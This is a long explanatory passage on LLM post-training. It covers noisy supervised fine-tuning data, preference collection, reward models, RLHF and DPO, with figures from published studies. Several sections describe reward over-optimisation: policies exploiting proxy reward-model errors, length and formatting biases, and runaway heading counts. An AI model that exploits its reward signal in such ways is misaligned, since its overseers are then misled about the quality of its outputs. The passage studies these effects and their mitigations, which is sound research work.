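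Translation hardly suffered, perhaps because unrelated sentences have nothing in common that a model could learn. That can't be the whole explanation, since the wrong answers to questions were just as random and did much more damage. Some results are erratic. Llama-2 scored 52.2 on question answering with 30% wrong targets, far below its score with 40%, so small differences in the table mean little.

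Errors in the prompts did much less harm. In the same experiments, typing errors in about 10% of the input words barely changed most scores. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) found in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* that removing or shuffling words in the instructions sometimes improved performance.

The calculation above applies only to random errors, but errors in real datasets often follow a pattern. If annotators label every sarcastic review as positive, then e is 1 for sarcastic reviews, and the model learns the mistake as a rule. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites earlier work in which BERT, an older language model, coped well with artificial random errors but did substantially worse with realistic errors that depended on the input. Experiments with randomly flipped labels therefore probably make SFT look more tolerant of errors than it is.

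Training on wrong answers can also affect a model's behavior outside the task. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of right and wrong answers about coding, finance, health and law. When most of the training answers in finance, health or law were wrong, the models also gave more harmful responses to unrelated questions. The preprint describes the effect of 10% to 25% wrong data as "insignificant" in one place and dramatic in another, so it doesn't establish a safe level. Before this training, GPT-4o already answered 96% to 100% of the test questions acceptably, so wrong answers had far more room to lower its performance than correct answers had to raise it.

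### When the target includes the reasoning

Some experiments from 2025 and 2026 seem to show that the correctness of target answers hardly matters. The targets in these experiments are reasoning traces, long solutions in which a model works through a problem before giving a final answer. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 4,600 traces with fine-tuning it on versions corrupted in various ways. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

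| Training traces | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the model before this training) | 56.7 |
| Correct | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Correct, then 70% of digits randomized | 62.0 |
| Correct, then all digits randomized | 2.7 |
| Correct, then all steps shuffled | 56.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters much more than its content. They describe the loss from wrong answers as only 3.2 points, but that is a third of the 9.6 points gained from training. The result with all digits randomized also shows that content matters once enough of it is corrupted.

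Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, found even less harm from wrong answers. They had a model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, and trained some models only on the 22,222 correct solutions and others only on the 25,778 wrong ones. Across several base models, the wrong solutions produced 94.7% of the improvement that the correct ones did. Even on the problems used for training, one model's accuracy rose by 21.5 points after training on wrong solutions, compared with 23.3 after training on correct ones.

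The loss function probably explains this. When a long trace contains one slip and a wrong final number, most of its steps are still sensible, so most terms in the loss train the model on something useful. When the whole target is an incorrect "yes", the only term is wrong. Yu and colleagues argue that the model learns habits, such as breaking a problem into parts, and applies them to knowledge it already has. As evidence, they found that models improved on new problems after training only on problems they could already solve.

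Wrong traces are also more likely than correct ones to come from hard problems, where a model has more to work through. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), training on 1,000 unfiltered traces gave a score of 50.0% on a competition mathematics exam, against 43.3% for training on only the 421 with correct answers. The filter removed many of the longest traces, but it also removed more than half the data, so the comparison doesn't isolate correctness. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that model-written traces with wrong answers can even be better targets than correct solutions written by people, and suggests that text closer to what the model would write itself is easier to learn from.

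Errors do more damage when they run through the whole solution. Misra, Vinod and Dai (*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, 2026) used a 1-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with short solutions. Their software put an error into one step of a solution and usually carried it through to the final answer. They counted a test problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. As the share of corrupted solutions rose to 100%, average accuracy fell from 43.6% to 13.8%, and with the most harmful kind of corruption it fell almost to zero.

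The team then trained each model further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, and accuracy recovered to about 60% whatever the earlier corruption. Starting from just eight three-line examples with wrong sums gave 69.3%, while reinforcement learning alone gave 35.0%. Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT mainly teaches the form of a solution. However, that conclusion depends on the second stage, which still needed correct answers to assign rewards, even though SFT did not need them as targets.

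### From dataset labels to model-written answers

If no dataset has an answer, a person can write one, as OpenAI's labelers did for InstructGPT. Writing thousands of demonstrations is slow and expensive, so researchers began using models to write them. In Self-Instruct, Wang and colleagues used GPT-3 to write both the instructions and the answers, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the result.

Self-Instruct started with 175 human-written tasks, each with one example. At each step, the software showed GPT-3 eight instructions, six written by people and two generated in earlier rounds, and GPT-3 continued the list with new ones. GPT-3 then wrote an input and an answer for each instruction. For classification tasks, it wrote the label first and then an input to fit it, because otherwise most of the inputs fit the same label. The software discarded instructions that were too similar to existing ones,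 as well as examples with the same input but different answers. This left 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples.

One member of Wang and colleagues' team checked a random sample of 200 examples from their dataset. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases and the input suited it in 79%, but the answer was correct and acceptable in only 58%. All three were valid in 54%. This is a terrible dataset by the standards of IMDB, yet they report that it raised GPT-3's score for overlap with reference answers by 33 points on the test tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions. That nearly matched the score of an early InstructGPT model trained on human demonstrations.

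They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 50,000 examples from each of two public collections, T0's training data and Super-NaturalInstructions. On the same test, the T0-data model scored 37.9, the Self-Instruct model 39.9, and the Super-NaturalInstructions model 49.5, though the last had trained on tasks in the same style as the test. The team then wrote 252 new instructions closer to what users want, such as help with emails. The Self-Instruct model did much better on these than both models trained on public data. The team rated the responses themselves, which may have favored their own method, but the result fits the earlier point about which tasks had labels. On these instructions, training on a wide range of tasks with many wrong answers was more useful than training on a narrow range with mostly correct ones.

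Better answers still helped the model, which did 10% better on the new instructions when the team kept the training instructions and inputs but had a stronger model rewrite the answers. Many developers now take their training answers from a stronger model and often check them against known solutions. Li and colleagues, for example, had a reasoning model solve mathematics and programming problems and kept about 17,000 solutions that matched the recorded answer or, for code, passed when run. Developers who do this use the ground-truth answer to choose which solutions to keep, then train their model on the text the stronger model wrote.

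## How are preferences between completions collected and used in training?

Preference-based training starts with a model that already writes passable completions, because people need completions to compare. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations, then used the resulting model to write most of the completions that labelers ranked.

### Collecting the rankings

OpenAI found its labelers through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Candidates took a screening test that compared their judgments with the researchers' about which texts were sensitive and which completions were better. They also wrote responses to a few sensitive prompts. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement and an average rating of 6 out of 7 for the responses.

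For each prompt, a labeler read between four and nine completions, rated each from 1 to 7, and then ranked them, with ties allowed. A ranking of K completions contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four completions give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The reward model's training set had about 33,000 prompts, compared with 13,000 for demonstrations. The rankings therefore contained between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before the team dropped the ties.

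Customers wrote 80% of the prompts used to collect rankings but only 11% of those used for demonstrations, because few people sent GPT-3 plain instructions before it could follow them. So even within InstructGPT, the switch from demonstrations to rankings also brought the training prompts closer to what customers wanted.

Labelers must be able to tell which completion is better, but they don't have to write the right answer or even know it. The comparison is easy for the story about the bear and hard for a question about unfamiliar code. Ouyang and colleagues generally told labelers to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, so the rankings probably covered the hardest questions least well.

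Labelers can also judge by different criteria than the researchers intended. In an earlier OpenAI project on summarisation, labelers liked summaries that copied sentences from the source, and the resulting model pleased the labelers but not the researchers. In response, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback on each labeler's work. Ouyang and colleagues later worked with their labelers in much the same way.

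More recent projects hire specialists. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA's public dataset of 40,476 comparisons, annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science prompts and work experience to judge code. They could search the internet but not consult a language model. Three to five people judged each pair on a six-point scale, from the first response being "much better" to the second being "much better", and justified their choice in a sentence or two.

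### From rankings to scores

A ranking gives the order of the completions but not how far apart they are. The usual way to turn it into scores is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each completion has a reward r, and that the probability of a person preferring completion A to completion B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

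If the rewards are equal, A has a 50% chance of being preferred. That chance rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, 88% if it is higher by 2, and 95% if it is higher by 3.

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, trace the Bradley-Terry formula to the study of human choice, where such models described how people choose between means of transport. Suppose a person perceives each option's reward with random error and picks the option whose reward seems higher. If the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the Bradley-Terry formula follows exactly.

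The formula can't represent circular preferences, but people sometimes have them, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. A reader might prefer one story to a second for its plot, the second to a third for its humor, and the third to the first because it is shorter. No set of scores is consistent with all three choices.

The reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced. Instead of a probability for every token, the new layer outputs one number for the whole completion. If the labeler preferred A to B, the loss for that pair is

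L = −log σ(r(A) − r(B))

The loss is about 0.31 when the model scores the preferred completion, A, one point above B, and about 1.31 when it scores A one point below B. In the second case, training raises A's score relative to B's. Adding 10 to every score would leave the loss unchanged, because it depends only on the difference between scores. Ouyang and colleagues set the average score of the labelers' demonstrations to zero to give the scores a fixed reference point.

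They averaged this loss over all the pairs in a ranking and processed each ranking as a unit. They had first shuffled the pairs together, so a completion from a ranking of nine could appear in eight separate updates, and the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, partly because training a larger one was sometimes unstable.

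### Training against the reward model

In the RLHF stage, the language model receives a prompt and generates a completion, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then makes the completion more likely if it scored better than expected and less likely if it scored worse, while limiting how much the model changes in one step. Another network, the value function, learns to predict the expected score.

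The quantity that training increases is the average, over prompts and the model's own completions, of

r(y) − β log [p(y | x) / p_SFT(y | x)]

Here p is the model in training and p_SFT is the supervised model it started from. The second term is the KL penalty. If training has made a completion 100 times as likely, the logarithm is about 4.6, and with InstructGPT's β of 0.02 the deduction is about 0.09. The average of that logarithm over the model's completions is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from the supervised model. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the model from always writing the same kind of completion and keeps completions close to the ones the reward model learned to judge. InstructGPT's objective also included ordinary text prediction on pretraining data, to limit the alignment tax.

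The objective has an exact solution, which Zeng and colleagues derive from the same theory of choice:

p*(y | x) = p_SFT(y | x) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose two completions start out equally likely and one scores a point higher. With β = 1, the optimal model produces the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as often. With β = 0.02, the ratio is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, so the optimal model would in practice never produce the lower-scoring one. InstructGPT's training ended after 256,000 completions, presumably far from this optimum, so the result depends on the length of training as well as the size of the penalty.

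### How DPO removes the reward model

Nobody can compute Z(x), since that would require a sum over every possible completion. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to avoid it. They solved the equation above for the reward:

r(y) = β log [p*(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The reference model p_ref is the model before preference training, usually the same supervised model as in RLHF. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Z(x) depends on the prompt and not on the completion, so it has the same value for both and cancels. The reward model's loss then contains only the probabilities of the two language models:

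L = −log σ( β log [p(A | x) / p_ref(A | x)] − β log [p(B | x) / p_ref(B | x)] )

At the start of training, p and p_ref are identical, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the model makes A more likely relative to B than the reference model does. With β = 0.1, an implied reward difference of 1 requires the ratio of A's probability to B's to be e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times what it is under the reference model. Over 100 tokens, a change of about 10% per token is enough.

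Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred completion and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is larger when the model's implied rewards rank the rejected completion higher. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

In theory, RLHF and DPO have the same optimum, but they can produce different models. RLHF scores what the model currently writes, while DPO normally uses a fixed set of completions, some of which the model may no longer be likely to write. With a fixed set, DPO can't discover a good kind of completion that the set lacks. Raheja and Pochhi add that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the optimum, not during training, so it overfits more easily.

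### How noisy the labels are

Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group of labelers, who supplied no training data and took no screening test, agreed with each other on 77.3%. Rates were similar for the researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project, who agreed with each other 73% of the time and with their labelers 77% of the time.

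To test whether a reward model learns only the preferences of particular people, Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted the held-out labelers' choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the labelers they had trained on. Guessing would give 50%, and disagreement between labelers limits how much higher a model can score. If two labelers choose independently and agree 72.6% of the time, a perfect predictor of the majority's choice would match a single labeler 84% of the time when every comparison is equally difficult, but only 73% when some are obvious and the rest are coin tosses. The reward models may therefore have been close to the limit already.

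Newer datasets have similar amounts of noise. Human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 sampled pairs in *TaP* (2025), which generates preference data using a taxonomy of topics. Clearer instructions can reduce disagreement. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), which tests reward models on prompts that include images, reports that rewriting the instructions raised the share of comparisons without disagreement from 63% to 75%.

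Some of the noise comes from people disagreeing with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but it suggests that a label for a close comparison carries little information. The researchers used only the "much better" labels to test models.

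HelpSteer3-Preference reports a much better weighted kappa of 0.89. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1, and the weighted version counts large disagreements more heavily. However, Wang, Zeng and colleagues calculated it after keeping only the three annotations that agreed most for each pair and discarding pairs on which those three still differed widely. The figure describes the cleaned dataset and doesn't show that specialists agree more often than other people.

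### Whose preferences a model learns

Nineteen of OpenAI's labelers answered a demographic survey. 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this group doesn't represent the people who use or are affected by the models. The researchers' own preferences also influenced the data, since they wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases. OpenAI's customers influenced it too, because their prompts determined what the labelers compared. For most of the project, these customers came from a waitlist that had begun with OpenAI employees.

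The instructions given to labelers can change which completion they prefer. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to put helpfulness to the user first during training data collection, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The reward model therefore learned a somewhat different standard from the one the team used to evaluate the trained model.

To save money, most comparisons were judged by a single labeler, so the data rarely shows where people disagree. Collecting more labels only partly solves this. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that identifying groups of annotators with different tastes requires rankings of at least three completions, not just pairwise choices. InstructGPT had such rankings, but its loss splits them into pairs and fits one score for everybody. Dropping outlying judgments from HelpSteer3-Preference removes careless work but also sincere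 minority opinions.

Annotators' habits also differ between companies. In that dataset, Scale AI's annotators tended to express clear preferences, while Translated's, who handled languages other than English, were more likely to rate the two responses as nearly equal. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have encouraged stronger judgments, or that the non-English prompts were easier, so the responses differed less.

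### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model only estimates what people prefer, and training searches for completions that it scores highly, which can include ones it overrates as well as good ones. If the model's errors were normally distributed, independent of true quality and as variable as true quality, half of any increase in the score would reflect a real improvement in quality. Such errors would slow improvement but never reverse it. In practice, quality does eventually fall, which is called over-optimisation.

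Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens. Asking people to judge completions throughout training would have been very expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs, and the team trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

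The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score R followed these curves:

- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n completions and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score, with no further training. The constant a determines how quickly quality first improves, and b determines how quickly the proxy's errors offset that improvement. The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested its prediction with n as high as 60,000, which is stronger evidence than a close fit to data they already had.

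More comparisons raised the gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Larger proxies also did better. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation but didn't over-optimise any faster. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller model's.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the best gold score that best-of-n could reach depends on the amount of preference data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The score grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Their theory predicts this, although plain log M fits almost as well. Under the theoretical formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. The pattern held, with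 a slightly looser fit, when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels.

The theory also suggests letting the model's KL divergence from its starting point grow with log M, since a smaller limit wastes some of the information in the data and a larger one risks over-optimisation. In both studies a model supplied the preferences, so the shape of the curves is better established than the point at which a model trained on people's choices would start to get worse.

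DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements of the completions replacing the gold score.

The KL penalty is the usual defence, but Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like stopping training early. For a given KL divergence, models trained with the penalty had no better gold scores than models trained without it. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. Collecting new comparisons of the current model's completions addresses the problem more directly, because it corrects the reward model on the kind of text it now has to score. InstructGPT did this to a small extent.

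Developers can also train several reward models and combine their scores, since a completion that exploits one model's mistake may not score highly on the others. Pessimistic methods lower a completion's score when the reward model's estimate rests on little evidence. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which both approaches helped, though one concludes that combining reward models reduces the exploitation of their mistakes without eliminating it.

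### Length and style

A reward model can also be consistently wrong in the same direction, and length is the best-known example. Stiennon and colleagues' models learned to write longer summaries, and length explained about a third of their largest feedback-trained model's advantage over the supervised one. After they adjusted for length, people still preferred that model's summaries to the human-written references about 65% of the time, down from roughly 70%. Some of the preference for length is reasonable, because a longer summary can cover more of the original post, but it becomes a fault when the model adds words without adding information.

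SimPO, a variant of DPO, corrects for length by dividing the log-probability of each completion by its length, so that long completions gain no automatic advantage. But the 2024 study of over-optimisation in DPO found that adding a length correction to the objective didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied on length more than larger ones did.

Formatting can mislead a reward model in a similar way. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models tended to pick up superficial cues such as text format when the training data contained pairs that reflected opposite preferences. Stating what the user was looking for in each pair helped the team avoid such conflicts. Formatting can also distort tests of reward models. Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out that in RewardBench, once the standard test, the correct solutions to mathematics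 problems put the final answer in a box and the incorrect ones didn't, so a reward model could do well on these problems just by scoring boxed answers higher.

### What each kind of training costs

| Training | New human work | Models running during training |
|---|---|---|
| Multitask instruction fine-tuning | A few templates per dataset | One |
| SFT on demonstrations | Write a response to each prompt | One |
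| RLHF | Compare or rank completions for each prompt | Four: the language model, its starting version, the reward model and the value function |
| DPO | Compare completions for each prompt | Two: the language model and its starting version |

Rafailov and colleagues write that human comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. That is plausible for long or difficult responses, but less clear for those in InstructGPT, where labelers' demonstrations averaged only 38 tokens for prompts they wrote themselves and 88 for customers' prompts. Writing 38 tokens may well take less time than reading and ranking nine completions, though the ranking produces 36 pairs.

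Published prices are rare and hard to compare. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, one cent per comparison. Three workers judged each pair, so a majority verdict cost three cents. These comparisons were used to evaluate a finished model and required no special knowledge. HelpSteer3-Preference must have cost far more per pair, because it kept three judgments for each of its 40,476 pairs, all with written reasons and many from people with degrees or professional experience.

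RLHF also takes more computation than SFT, about twelve times as much for the largest InstructGPT (60 petaflop/s-days against 4.9). In RLHF, the model has to generate new completions throughout training, and other networks have to evaluate each one. The 60 petaflop/s-days also include the text prediction that Ouyang and colleagues mixed in, with eight passages of pretraining text per generated completion, so reinforcement learning alone would have taken less. DPO avoids much of the extra computation by not generating completions during training, but people or another model still have to compare completions beforehand.

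## What does a comparison teach that a reference answer does not?

A reference answer gives a model one text to copy. A comparison gives it two texts and a reader's ranking of them, which shows the direction in which to improve but not how far to go.

### Three stories about a bear

Suppose a model answers the prompt about the bear at the beach with one of three stories, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Demonstrators given the same prompt write A 20% of the time, B 30% and C 50%. With enough demonstrations, the average SFT loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal those shares. The starting probabilities affect how long training takes but not the final probabilities.

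For preference training, suppose readers' choices fit rewards of 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, so that they pick C over A 88% of the time. The RLHF optimum is each starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), with the results rescaled to add up to one. With β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.7 and 7.4. The products are 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, and dividing them by their total of 2.79 gives the third row of the table. Halving β squares the multipliers.

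| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| SFT optimum | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Preference optimum, β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Preference optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 |

The SFT optimum and the preference optimum with β = 1 are nearly the same here only because of the numbers chosen. If C took more effort and demonstrators wrote it just 5% of the time, SFT would lower its probability from 0.20 to 0.05. Its probability at the preference optimum would stay at 0.53, because readers' opinion of C doesn't depend on how often anybody writes it. Comparisons can therefore make a model better than its typical demonstrator if readers recognise good work they would seldom produce themselves.

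Changing the starting model, by contrast, changes the preference optimum but not the SFT optimum, because preference training adjusts the model's existing probabilities while SFT replaces them with the demonstrators'. If the model starts with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, the SFT optimum is the same as before, but the preference optimum with β = 1 becomes 0.74, 0.20 and 0.06. The best story is then six times as likely as it was in the starting model, but still rare.

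### What one training step changes

SFT also lowers the probability of other texts, but without regard to their quality. A model computes a score for each option and converts the scores into probabilities. If each story had its own independent score, an SFT step on B with a learning rate of 1 would raise B's score by 0.7 (one minus its probability) and lower A's by 0.5 and C's by 0.2 (their probabilities). A DPO step on the label "B over A", with β = 1 and the same learning rate, would raise B's score by 0.5, lower A's by 0.5 and leave C's unchanged.

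| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After SFT on B | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| After DPO on B over A | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

C is the best of the three stories, and SFT on B, the second best, makes C less likely. The comparison does not have this effect, because it concerns only A and B. In a real network, however, the completions share parameters, so a label about A and B can also change the probability of C. If B beats A because it has a fuller plot, and C's plot is fuller still, the training step may well make C more likely.

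The rejected completion is also useful because, when the model wrote both completions, the label applies to mistakes the model actually makes. Demonstrations come from another source and rarely contain those mistakes.

### Forward and reverse KL

Theorists often describe the difference between SFT and RLHF in terms of KL divergence, whose value depends on which of the two distributions the average is taken over. SFT minimises forward KL, averaged over the texts demonstrators write, while RLHF minimises reverse KL to the reweighted distribution in the table above, averaged over the texts the model writes.

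Forward KL heavily penalises omissions. If the model never generated story A but kept stories B and C in the right proportions, the forward KL from the demonstrators would be infinite, because they sometimes write A. The reverse KL from the preference optimum with β = 1 would be only about 0.2.

Reverse KL penalizes bad text more heavily than forward KL does. If the model puts 10% of its probability on a garbled story that demonstrators never write and that has a probability of 0.0001 under the preference optimum, the forward KL is about 0.1 and the reverse KL about 0.6. Raheja and Pochhi describe this as a trade-off between "mode-covering" (including every kind of acceptable text) and "mode-seeking" (concentrating on some kinds).

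The direction of the KL matters for real models, which can only approximate their targets, but not in the three-story example, where the model can match either target exactly. The description also fits RLHF better than DPO, which normally trains on a fixed set of pairs.

### Learning from answers worse than the model's own

If a comparison teaches a model the direction from worse to better, the model might improve from pairs in which both answers are worse than what it already writes. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, where "delta" means the difference in quality between the two answers.

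They started from UltraFeedback, a public collection of model answers with preference labels, and removed every answer written by a model rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In the remaining pairs, a weak answer was preferred to a weaker one. They then trained two Llama models, either by SFT on the preferred answers or by DPO on the pairs. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and similar skills.

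| Model | Before | SFT on preferred answers | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

The larger model lost 7.8 points when SFT trained it to copy the weak answers and gained 0.6 when DPO trained it on the comparisons. That is a gap of 8.4 points between two methods that used the same preferred answers. The drop from SFT was especially large on AlpacaEval 2, where another model judges responses to open-ended requests. SFT lowered the larger model's score there from 24.9 to 8.9, while DPO raised it to 26.3.

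A second experiment defined quality as the number of sections with bold headings, so that it would be easy to count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 such sections per response before training.

| Training | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Sections per response afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 sections | None | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 sections | None | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 sections | None | 2.9 |
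| DPO | 3 sections | 2 sections | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 sections | 3 sections | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 3 sections | 6.1 |

Reversing the pairs reversed the effect, and pairs with equal numbers of sections had almost no effect, so the result came from the difference in section count rather than from DPO in general. The increase also went further than any reader would want. At 81 sections, the model was turning nearly every word into a heading. Preferring three sections to two doesn't imply that more is always better, but nothing in the training data indicated a limit. SFT was also less exact than theory suggests, since training on nine sections produced almost 25.

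Geng and colleagues then tested general quality instead of headings. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a related 3-billion-parameter model each answered 50,000 prompts. DPO trained the larger model to prefer its own answers to the smaller model's, so no preferred answer was better than one it could already write. Its average score across eight benchmarks still rose from 63.9 to 64.3, with gains on seven of them. Training it to prefer the smaller model's answers lowered the average to 63.2, and SFT on its own answers lowered it slightly more, to 62.7.

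### Matching a model trained on stronger answers

The gains were larger for a model that had been through SFT but not yet preference training. Tülu 3 is a well-documented open model whose developers built their preference pairs from the answers of much larger models, with GPT-4o as the judge. Geng and colleagues started with the 8-billion-parameter version after SFT and replaced the preference pairs with ones that were easier to produce. A small model wrote all the preferred answers, an even smaller one wrote all the rejected answers, and nobody judged them. The table gives averages on 11 benchmarks.

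| DPO data | Preferred model's own score | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | Several models, mostly much stronger | 63.0 |

The best of the cheap datasets matched the original. GPT-4o's judgements for the original alone had cost about $10,000, and generating the answers with the small models took about 6% of the original computation. On 80.5% of the best dataset's pairs, GPT-4o's labels matched the rule that the larger model's answer is better. Using those labels instead of the rule made little difference.

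Some of this improvement may still have come from copying. Qwen 2.5 3B was no better than the Tülu model on average, but it scored about twice as high on MATH, a set of competition problems (63.1 against 31.2). The Tülu model's rise to 42.6 on MATH is therefore weak evidence that it learned from the difference alone. IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions that a program can check, provides clearer evidence. The Tülu model rose from 71.3 to 78.6 there, even though the two Qwen models scored only 64.0 and 44.2.

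Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, a larger quality gap between preferred and rejected answers improved results up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, after which results levelled off. The quality of the preferred answers mattered less once it matched that of the model being trained. SFT improved the model only when the answers came from a stronger model, and even SFT on a 72-billion-parameter model's answers helped less than DPO with a 3-billion-parameter model's answers as the preferred ones. This comparison somewhat favours DPO, because the Tülu model had already had SFT on strong answers.

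### Why the difference can be useful

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the result for logistic regression, a simple method of sorting inputs into two classes. Each classifier corresponds to an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and its error rate depends on the angle between its arrow and the correct one. A student that is wrong 20% of the time would get worse by copying a teacher that is wrong 40% or 47% of the time. But the better teacher's arrow is closer to the correct direction than the worse teacher's, so subtracting the worse arrow from the better one leaves an arrow that points partly in the correct direction.

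The difference also contains the teachers' individual mistakes. In a space with many dimensions, these are usually almost perpendicular to the student's mistakes and so don't reinforce them. Training for too long would still fit the student to the teachers' mistakes, and the useful part of the signal shrinks as the student approaches the correct answer. The proof assumes a linear classifier and random inputs, so it explains how a student can learn from two bad teachers but doesn't show that language models learn this way.

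A positive difference in quality doesn't always help. When the preferred answers came from Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from its 32- or 14-billion-parameter models, DPO made the Tülu model worse. The probabilities of both answers fell during training, which the DPO loss allows as long as the rejected answer's falls faster. Geng and colleagues suspect the drop is most harmful when both answers are much better than the model's own, since training then pushes the model away from good writing.

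### The same idea in reasoning

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, applied the idea to reasoning traces. They trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, on mathematics problems with two kinds of pairs. In the strong pairs, a correct trace from DeepSeek-R1 was preferred to an incorrect one from the same model. In the weak pairs, a 7-billion-parameter model's trace was preferred to a 3-billion-parameter model's, and nobody checked the answers. SFT on the strong traces improved Nemotron and SFT on the weak ones made it worse, but DPO improved it by similar amounts with both kinds of pairs.

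Lee and colleagues also tested whether it matters that the preferred trace reaches the right answer. All four combinations of correct and incorrect traces raised mathematics accuracy, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Preferring correct to incorrect traces worked best, but even preferring incorrect to correct ones helped. They conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer.

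Another explanation is that part of the gain has little to do with the comparison. All these traces came from one model, so when both answers in a pair were right, or both wrong, they should have differed little in quality on average. In the experiment with bold sections, pairs with no difference had almost no effect and reversed pairs did harm, but here both kinds helped. Training on reasoning traces with DPO may be useful in itself, with the order of the pair adding about a percentage point.

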